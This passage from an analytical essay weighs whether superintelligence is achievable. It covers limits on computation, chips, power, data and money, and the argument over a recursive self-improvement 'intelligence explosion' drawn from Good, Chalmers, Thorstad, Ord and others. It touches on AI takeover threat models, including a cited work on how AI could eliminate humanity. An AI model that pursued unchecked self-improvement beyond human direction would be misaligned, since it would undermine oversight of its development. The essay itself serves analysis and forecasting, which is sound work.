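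We can still make useful predictions about chaotic systems. We can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the temperature there on a particular day next year. People and machines can also control some things they can't predict. Nobody knows which way a pencil balanced on its point will fall, but a fast enough machine could keep it upright with small corrections.

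Ord adds that other agents can be as hard to predict as chaotic systems. In rock, paper, scissors, someone who chooses by rolling a die will win a third of the rounds on average, lose a third and draw a third, even against a superintelligence.

### Facts that only experiments supply

A reasoner can't deduce a fact that the available evidence leaves open. Suppose two theories about a drug fit every result so far but predict different effects in patients over 80. Reasoning alone can't settle which theory is right until someone gives the drug to such patients or finds other evidence that separates the theories.

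Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, but only up to a point. If a fault has 1,024 equally likely causes and each test gives a yes or no answer, someone who checks one cause at a time will need about 512 tests on average. A better investigator picks tests that rule out half the remaining causes, and needs ten. Nobody can do better than ten on average, because each answer can at best halve the possibilities. A competent engineer who knew the halving method would do as well as a superintelligence here, though the superintelligence might be better at listing the possible causes or at devising tests that give more than a yes or no.

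Genewein and colleagues explain that even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, has to learn from observations, although its way of learning makes the fewest prediction errors on average over all computable environments. They also point out that simulations can't replace every experiment. Nobody can simulate weather, living organisms or economies precisely enough for some purposes, so researchers have to wait for real events. Having to wait would also slow a machine's effects on the world.

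A fact that nobody knows may follow from data that people already have. Each scientist reads only a small part of what others publish, and a machine that read all of it might notice connections that everyone had missed. We don't know how much of today's ignorance would disappear this way.

### From the existence of limits to limits near human ability

Limits on intelligence would keep machines near the human level only if people were already close to those limits. Critics sometimes argue that machines will stop near our level because limits exist, but the speed of light limits both runners and aircraft, and aircraft still travel much faster than runners.

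Human intelligence is far below the physical limits, so those limits don't rule out a machine that surpasses it. Brains have to fit inside a skull and run on the energy in food, and people have to exchange ideas through speech and writing. Genewein and colleagues point out that machines don't have these restrictions. Developers can give a machine more working memory, copy the machine along with everything it has learned, and let the copies share their experience directly. All of these advantages grow with more computation.

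For some tasks, people are already at or near the limit. We predict fair coin tosses as well as anything could, and a good engineer can find the fault in ten tests. In chess, the best achievable play was far above that of the best human, so the gap between human performance and the limit has to be worked out for each task.

### From more computation to more intelligence

Even if computation can grow enormously, intelligence may not grow with it. In brute-force search, 23 orders of magnitude more computation lets a program look only 15 moves further ahead. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about programs that approximate AIXI. These programs improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

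Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make a system excel at every intellectual task. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Performance may level off on tasks that lack such a check, such as judging whether a long-term plan is wise, no matter how much computation developers add.

A more careful version of the argument starts from a program that already matches a person and needs no more computation than the brain. If hardware reached the Landauer limit, 20 watts could run 600,000 copies of it. If developers could instead use all the extra computation to speed up a single copy, it would do a year's thinking in under a minute. Running one copy faster is harder than running more copies, because more operations per joule don't make each operation finish sooner, and many steps of reasoning have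 to wait for earlier ones. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of faster human-level systems would amount to superintelligence.

This version supports what Bostrom called speed and collective superintelligence, provided someone first writes the human-level program. It gives much less support to quality superintelligence, since the copies might all fail at the same kinds of problem. They would also lack the same facts and still have to wait for the same experiments.

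## Limits set by chips, electricity, data and money

The laws of physics allow far more computation than anyone uses today, but someone has to build the machines and pay for them. So far, each advance in AI has taken several times as much computation as the one before. The objection from resources is that increases of this size will soon become unaffordable, so progress will nearly stop while machines are still close to human level.

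Tim Dettmers, a professor known for methods that let large AI models run on cheaper hardware, made this case in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay of December 2025. Dettmers argues as follows:

1. In every field, steady progress requires exponentially growing resources.
2. For years, better graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most AI models) supplied that growth, so companies got steady gains for a roughly steady rise in spending.
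3. GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-off changes, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4.
4. Better ways of connecting chips within racks and data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. Costs therefore now grow exponentially, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, predicts that growth will flatten once AI reaches human-level knowledge, within a factor of ten. The upper limit it proposes is an AI comparable to a very intelligent person who remembers everything people know.

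Kelly also appealed to cost in his 2017 essay for The Technium. He argued that a machine could think very much like a person only if it ran on something like brain tissue, and that making a human would be cheaper. This is an argument against imitating people, but a superintelligence doesn't have to think as we do, and Kelly expected silicon machines to think in other ways. His other claim, that the inputs to AI grow exponentially while its abilities rise one level at a time, is closer to Dettmers's first premise.

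### How much computation a fall in error costs

A language model learns by predicting text, and researchers measure how wrong its predictions are. The error falls in a regular way as developers use more computation, a pattern known as a scaling law. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by a careers nonprofit, points out that these are regularities in data and not laws of nature. A common form is

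error = floor + A × C^(−a)

where C is the computation used in training, A is a constant, and *a* sets how quickly the error falls. The floor is the error that remains however much computation developers add, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose that *a* is 0.1, and that we measure the removable part of the error so that today's model scores 1.0.

| Removable error | Computation, compared with today | Multiple of the previous row |
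|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 3.8 |
| 0.6 | 165 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 6.2 |

Each row removes the same amount of error but requires a larger multiple of computation than the row before. Halving the removable error takes about a thousand times as much computation as today, and halving it again takes about a million times as much as today. The first halving would take five years if computation grew fourfold a year, or 17 years if it grew by 50% a year.

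But error in predicting text does not directly measure ability. In the earlier example of a 50-step job, making a tenth as many mistakes turned almost certain failure into probable success. Genewein and colleagues think that as effective compute grows exponentially, new capabilities could grow linearly, exponentially, or at any rate in between.

Training with more computing power has sometimes improved models less than developers hoped. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) recalls that Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4, and that the resulting model "wasn't very good". Lockwood was helping to run a large training cluster at Microsoft at the time. But 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's Mythos model performed well ahead of the trend, and that the leading explanation is a much larger run of pretraining, the first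 stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Growth in pretraining has slowed somewhat, which 80,000 Hours attributes to developers finding better uses for their computation. Developers now train models on problems with checkable answers and let them reason for longer before answering. We therefore can't use a scaling law for one method to predict when overall progress will slow. Dettmers could reply that new methods are one-off gains too, and that developers will eventually run out of them.

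### Chips and memory

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs, a type of AI chip, with as much computing power as two million Nvidia H100 chips. That was twice the computing power it shipped the previous quarter, though the number of chips rose only about 65%, because customers were moving to more powerful TPUs.

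More powerful chips may also cost more, so they don't refute Dettmers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, but that average can't show what has happened since 2018. The two sides may also count improvements differently, because Dettmers treats less precise arithmetic as a one-off change, while someone measuring the trend could count it as ordinary improvement.

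Memory is currently the tightest constraint. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes all three major suppliers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will continue through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for a supplier's new production lines. Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia also expects shortages until at least 2027.

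The other main bottleneck in 2025 was advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply of both that year. But TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a projection that the packaging shortfall will shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips.

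Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. This fits Dettmers's view that as transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes cheap and memory relatively expensive, though a shortage alone could also push up memory prices.

The next constraint is likely to be the factories that make the chips. Until recently, AI could grow by taking production capacity from phones and other products. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity, so after one more doubling, growth would depend on how fast TSMC can build factories. Epoch's figure for 2025 was only about 12%, perhaps because it covers an earlier year and a wider range of production lines. If Epoch's figure is closer to the truth, AI has more room to grow before it reaches this limit.

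New chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. According to 80,000 Hours, from 2029 ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, the computing power available to AI would grow by about 50% a year, whereas it has recently grown three- to fivefold a year.

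### Electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, judged that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity to run short before chips did, but that order already looks doubtful, since shortages of memory and packaging were holding back chip production by 2025.

In a later forecast with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI found that the power needed to train a leading model had more than doubled every year. The largest single training run in 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. At the time of the forecast, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States at about 5 gigawatts.

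At the current rate of chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, according to 80,000 Hours, and another tenfold increase by 2030 would bring that to 40% or more. Supplying that much would require many new power plants, which regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay. The price of electricity is a smaller obstacle. Electricity is only a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it.

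### Training data

More computation helps pretraining much less if developers have no new text to use it on. If companies already train on 10% of everything in books and on the internet, as the forum essay assumes, using all of it would give them only ten times as much data. The essay predicts small gains from that increase because models need exponentially more data to improve steadily.

Other estimates of the data shortage vary widely. A sceptic in the dialogue *Will scaling work?* claimed that developers needed 100,000 times more data than they had. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a 2026 forecast, projects that a model trained in 2028 will have a quarter of the data it should have, and that one trained in 2031 will have a fifteenth. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out between about 2027 and 2029.

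Developers can get around part of the shortage of data by generating more. They give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that a program can verify, and train the next model on them. That model solves harder problems, and its solutions supply more training data. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 AI had solved nearly all of the problems.

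By September 2026, Epoch AI listed six previously unsolved research problems as solved by AI, according to 80,000 Hours. This is strong evidence against a limit near the level of existing human knowledge, at least in mathematics. AI models have since produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis.

The evidence is much weaker for tasks where nobody can check an answer quickly, such as planning a business or managing a project that lasts for years. 80,000 Hours finds some signs that reasoning skills carry over from checkable problems, but *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that training on those problems mostly brings out abilities the model had already acquired from text. Such training also accounts for most training computation now, up from a tiny share in 2024, so it can no longer grow faster than the total. A data shortage could therefore leave us with machines that far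 surpass people in mathematics and programming but not in most other work. Such machines would not be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

### Money

80,000 Hours projects that by about 2028 companies will be able to train a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. Amodei has estimated that a model that size would cost about $10 billion. Leading AI companies can afford this, since they already take in about $100 billion a year. Another hundredfold increase in computation would require trillions of dollars, which they could raise only if AI earned trillions.

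At present, revenue is growing fast enough. According to 80,000 Hours, it tripled in 2024, rose 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 5.5-fold a year by September 2026. But if $100 billion tripled every year, it would exceed $200 trillion after seven years, which is more than the whole world economy produces in a year. So whatever AI can do by then, revenue growth has to slow sharply by the early 2030s.

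A disappointing generation of models could make the slowdown come sooner, because investors fund the next round of chips in the hope of profit. Dettmers adds that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have come close to the best models with far fewer resources, which could leave the largest investors with hardware that loses its value. This is a good reason to doubt the leading companies' business plans, but it also weakens his own objection, because progress depends less on enormous budgets if small companies can nearly match the leaders cheaply.

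### Whether efficiency makes up the difference

Counting chips and dollars leaves out improvements in software. Genewein and colleagues estimate the annual growth of effective compute by multiplying three growth factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. They warn that each factor is uncertain, and some estimates of the factor for algorithms are as high as six.

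If investment stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year. In the scaling example, halving the removable error would then take 4.6 years, compared with three years if effective compute grew tenfold each year.

That calculation assumes that algorithms will keep improving at the same rate even if growth in hardware spending slows. 80,000 Hours doubts this, because researchers need computation to test their ideas and each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If growth in both computation and the number of researchers slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

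Estimates of software progress tend to measure how much less computation new methods need to reach an old standard. For example, researchers can now match a 2012 image-recognition program with far less computation than it needed. Reducing the computation needed for something machines can already do may be easier than extending what they can do.

The forum essay compares AI with sorting algorithms, where the biggest gains in efficiency came in the 1950s and later ones were small. Readers replied that people learn from far less data than language models do, which means that much better learning algorithms must be possible. The essayist agreed that the argument about algorithms was the essay's weakest, but suggested that much of our learning may have happened in advance, through evolution.

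Existing chips also have some unused capacity. Replying to the hardware argument, Dan Fu of Together AI points out that training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform (summarised in the company's *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, 2025). Perfect use would give a one-time fivefold gain, equivalent to little more than a year of fourfold annual growth. Even that may be unattainable, because processors often sit idle waiting for data from memory, the problem Dettmers describes.

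### Falling prices for existing abilities

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The prices customers pay for a given benchmark score have fallen faster, by 5- to 13-fold a year, partly because of competition between suppliers.

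Cheaper computation for today's abilities doesn't by itself produce more advanced ones. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced systems might need much more computation, which would offset some of the savings.

Falling costs matter for collective superintelligence, which depends on having many minds working together. An extremely expensive superintelligence also might not stay expensive for long. A government could spend $1 billion on a single run for an important problem, and if costs kept falling at the same rate, a small company could repeat the run ten years later.

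### What follows from a brain that runs on 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs use. Human-level intelligence therefore doesn't inherently require vast amounts of electricity, and today's data centres are enormous because current chips and training methods are inefficient. But we can't infer from the brain how to build anything so efficient, or how long it would take to find out. The 20 watts also covers only the running of a finished brain, not the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced it.

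The brain also provides no direct evidence about intelligence above the human level. Dettmers thinks our species has reached its physical limits of intelligence, because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support two larger brains. But this limit comes from human digestion, so it doesn't apply to data centres.

The brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on 20 watts, but this supports the case for superintelligence only if such efficient systems can be run in large numbers or at higher speed. A one-gigawatt power plant could in principle run 50 million systems at 20 watts each. That is far more than the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence, though the systems would also have to work well together.

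### Delay and impossibility

Most of these constraints would slow growth without stopping it. At 50% a year, computing power still grows tenfold in less than six years. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that matching the growth of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release could take 20 to 25 years once the slowdown begins. It also suggests that the delay could last decades if current methods fall short by about 2030. Such a delay would make most companies' forecasts wrong, but superintelligence would still be possible.

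Growth in computation would have to become far slower to rule out superintelligence in practice. If chips and algorithms stopped improving and AI already took the largest share of the economy that people would accept, computation could grow only as fast as the economy. At 3% a year, a tenfold increase would take 78 years, and halving the removable error in the scaling example would take more than 230 years.

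Dettmers comes close to predicting this. He thinks that GPUs can no longer improve meaningfully and that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, is nearly the best that physics allows. But his evidence mostly concerns one type of chip and one type of network. In Ord's terms, these are ceilings on particular hardware and algorithms, and developers might get past them by switching to something else. The brain, for example, has a very different and much more efficient design. Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong, but sales of computing power and results in mathematics grew rapidly in the first of those years.

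His title also claims more than his argument about resources supports. He requires AGI to do physical as well as mental work, and he calls superintelligence a fantasy because he takes it to mean a machine that improves itself without bound. Bostrom's definition requires neither physical work nor unbounded self-improvement, so a machine that far exceeded humans in virtually all cognitive domains would meet it even if it then stopped improving.

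Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would need. Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) assumed for the sake of argument that larger models would be enough to reach more general ability, and still found the necessary scale very uncertain. If superintelligence needs a hundred times today's computation, the slowdown after 2028 would postpone it by a few years. If it needs a trillion times as much, supplying that computation would take about 68 years even at 50% annual growth, and most of the gain would have to come from better algorithms.

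## Whether AI-driven research could outrun diminishing returns

If the supply of chips grows more slowly after 2028, most further progress will have to come from better software, and AI systems already do some of the research that produces it. I. J. Good thought that once machines were better than people at designing machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Critics expect progress to slow instead, because every discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make.

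### The argument from Good and Chalmers

In 2010 Chalmers turned Good's remark into an explicit argument. With its main assumption stated separately, it runs as follows:

1. People will build an AI system that is better than they are at designing AI systems.
2. That system will design a better one, which will design a better one in turn.
3. *Proportional gains:* any increase in a system's intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in its ability to design intelligent systems, so the percentage gains don't shrink from one generation to the next.
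4. The cycle will repeat many times before anything stops it.
5. Therefore, AI systems will leave people far behind.

Chalmers used "far behind" to mean that the machine would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres could form the cycle together, provided that each round's improvements add to the capacity for further improvement. The argument therefore doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code.

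The argument depends mostly on the assumption that gains are proportional. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the fiftieth is 117 times better than the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no generation will be more than about 21% better than the starting point. Every system in that series still designs a better one, so the premise that each AI can improve on itself doesn't guarantee large gains.

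Chalmers supported proportional gains by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He described the difference in their design abilities as relatively small, yet one designed a computer and the other would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this single example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains would stay proportional over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Intelligence is therefore different from the ability to design intelligent machines, and the argument depends on the two rising together.

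### Thorstad's case that growth would slow

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs very strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to the world's population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

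Thorstad's main objection is that ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but each doubling took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too.

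He also argues that a single bottleneck could hold back the whole process. If a machine speeds up nine tenths of a job without limit but can't speed up the rest, the job gets at most ten times faster. Physical constraints, such as the energy and factories that new hardware requires, would also slow growth.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computation had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. For chess and Go, however, the gains look linear only because the survey used Elo ratings instead of the odds of winning, which grew exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents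 to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now one such measure, although it covers a fairly narrow range of computer tasks.

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to this kind of criticism in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They discuss evidence that machine learning could sustain rapid growth, develop a mathematical model of the conditions such growth would need, and conclude that the singularity hypothesis still deserves serious attention. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that AI systems could improve enough in a short time to matter for safety.

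The most direct reply to the fishing comparison is that the number of people fishing would also grow. When AI systems do the research, each improvement in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Progress could therefore accelerate even as ideas became harder to find, as long as the research workforce grew faster than the difficulty.

### The condition for accelerating growth

Ord states this condition precisely, using an economic model of research that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computation. Its growth rate is

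growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

where *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The other two symbols determine whether growth speeds up:

- λ (lambda) is how well extra researchers add to progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.7, it multiplies the growth rate by only 1.6, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.
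- β (beta) is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by about 24%.

If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the computation available, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

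Suppose nobody adds more computation, so *C* is fixed. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, and growth is faster than exponential. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is less than β, the growth rate falls.

The following table shows all three cases with λ at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one year.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.7 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
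| Fifth doubling | 5 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

Ideas become harder to find in every column, so we can't tell which column we are in from Thorstad's observation alone. His figures for chips would fall on the accelerating side. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, there were about 21 doublings, and an 18-fold rise in difficulty means that each doubling made the next only about 14% harder. The number of AI researchers running on those chips would have doubled each time. But some of the extra effort was capital rather than labour, and adding researchers can't make up for a lack of factories. Progress in software may also become harder at a different rate.

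The equation describes efficiency, not intelligence. As *A* rises, the same chips do more research, but each AI researcher may be no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and notes that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion this way. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

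### Why the time per cycle matters

When β is 0.4 in the table, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 5.3 years, and the curve on a graph approaches a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, and he shows that even the mathematical result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, someone must design, train and test an AI system before it can help build its successor.

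Ord calls the time for one complete cycle of improvement the *generation time*. If a cycle never takes less than a month, there can be at most 12 a year. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains are. Growth could still be faster than exponential if the percentage gain kept rising from one cycle to the next.

Growth reaches a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If the first cycle takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, all of them together take four years. The cycles must shrink quickly enough, because lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also approach zero, but their sum has no limit. If the cycles do shrink quickly enough, a fixed gain per cycle is enough to produce an asymptote.

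Ord thinks the generation time is highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing today's lithography machines takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes it good at research, so improvements to them alone would soon run out.

He finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would accelerate while AI took over the research and shortened the cycle. Once the cycle couldn't get shorter, growth would settle at an exponential rate much faster than people achieve alone. Finally, it would level off as it approached one of the ceilings on intelligence or efficiency. Genewein and colleagues also expect such growth to flatten into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when the slowdown would begin.

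Even if returns diminish, the process could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### How strong the feedback is now

Ord's condition requires estimates of λ and β for AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate of how strongly better AI speeds up the research that produces it. They asked when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computation, and measured ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their calculation has four steps:

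1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has grown about threefold a year. The main inputs to research, staff and computation for experiments, have also grown about threefold. A given percentage increase in research effort therefore leads in time to about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
2. Data on past models suggest that a 1% increase in training computation raises a model's index score by about 0.065 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% increase in efficiency does the same.
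3. Gaining one point therefore takes about 15% more efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort.
4. If each extra point makes AI useful enough to raise research effort by at least 15%, every gain produces another at least as large.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining but that the feedback is probably getting stronger.

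The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. In Ord's notation, λ and β are about equal in the first step, which is on the border between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down. Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If progress is tenfold and the other steps stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. At 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18%.

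Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4% per point. But an average over the whole period could hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

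These calculations assume a fixed supply of computation, so they leave out another source of feedback. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback could make progress self-sustaining even where software improvements alone would not, though they expect this feedback to act more slowly.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

Adding AI researchers will help less if they all have to wait for the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into the final training of its models, with most of the rest going into experiments. If half the time on a project goes into waiting for experiments that can't run any faster, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. They could speed it up further if they chose experiments more wisely or learned more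 from small ones.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for computation. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 using changes in the relative prices of the two. If companies readily switch to whichever becomes cheaper, each can probably replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could run an experiment that randomly varies how much labour and computation research teams get. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

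There is some direct evidence that AI agents doing research run out of easy ideas. In July 2026 METR reported on agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. METR estimated from interviews with human contributors to the same task that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This pattern comes from a single run on one task, and more capable agents might find improvements that these missed.

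An algorithm can also improve quickly in one part and then stall because of another. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes. If AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other, total efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". It would look like the start of an explosion until the process AI couldn't improve accounted for nearly all the cost.

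AI companies have published several measures that suggest their research is speeding up:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers at decision points in AI research. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.
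- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

These companies are reporting on their own products, and none of the figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and the growth in OpenAI's computation measures only how much the company uses AI. Making better research decisions is closer to what an intelligence explosion would require, but someone still has to carry out the research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes useful research assistance from reliable improvement that continues with little human direction.

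The strength of the feedback can change as AI improves, so even a good measurement of it wouldn't settle the question. Ord warns that returns over a limited period, whether strong or weak, can't show whether an explosion is under way. He recommends tracking generation times as well, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report them.

### How far above people each outcome could go

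The speed of improvement doesn't determine where it stops. Machines would stay near the human level if each generation's gains shrank as quickly as in the halving example, or if there were a ceiling just above that level. Thorstad's objections make a sudden jump to superintelligence less likely, but they don't show that either of these conditions holds.

If growth is faster than exponential, machines could reach the limit of their capabilities within a few years, but the limit itself would be no higher. A bottleneck that held research to ten times its present speed would make them reach that limit later without lowering it.

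Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in a narrow set of abilities, such as programming, mathematics and improving algorithms. As with a data shortage, the result could be machines with very uneven abilities instead of superintelligence. But such a machine might discover more general learning methods that improve its other abilities.

Slow growth could also lead to a collective superintelligence, if the AI researchers worked well together. When β is 1.0 in the table, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, but efficiency still grows about a thousandfold in 30 years. If a company's chips could do the work of 10,000 human researchers at the start, the same chips could do the work of ten million by the end.

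## Whether human intelligence is already near the ceiling

If human thinking were already close to the best possible, ten million AI researchers might achieve little more than today's scientists do. Some critics argue that human thinking is that good. Some of them base this on what any computer can do in principle, and others on the trade-offs that every mind faces. We can also check the claim against tasks where researchers have measured how much better machines perform than people.

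### Deutsch's argument from universality

Some people worry that an advanced AI would be to us as we are to insects. The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that no machine could be:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is such a computer.
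4. People can therefore think anything that a machine can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can remove those limits, because people can use whatever makes machines faster.

These steps mostly concern hardware. Deutsch makes a separate claim about software, that people are "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper already do. If we lack something else, he argues, part of the world has no explanation, and he compares believing that to believing in the supernatural.

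The second half of this reply assumes what it sets out to prove, that people can grasp every explanation. Unless we already know that, something could have an explanation that people can't grasp. One participant in the discussion points out that we couldn't easily check the assumption, because if an idea were beyond everyone, no one would think of it.

The hardware argument also doesn't show that human intelligence is near the ceiling. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made the right changes to its neurons. If he is right, apes and people differ mainly in the programs their brains run, and two minds on universal hardware can differ greatly in ability.

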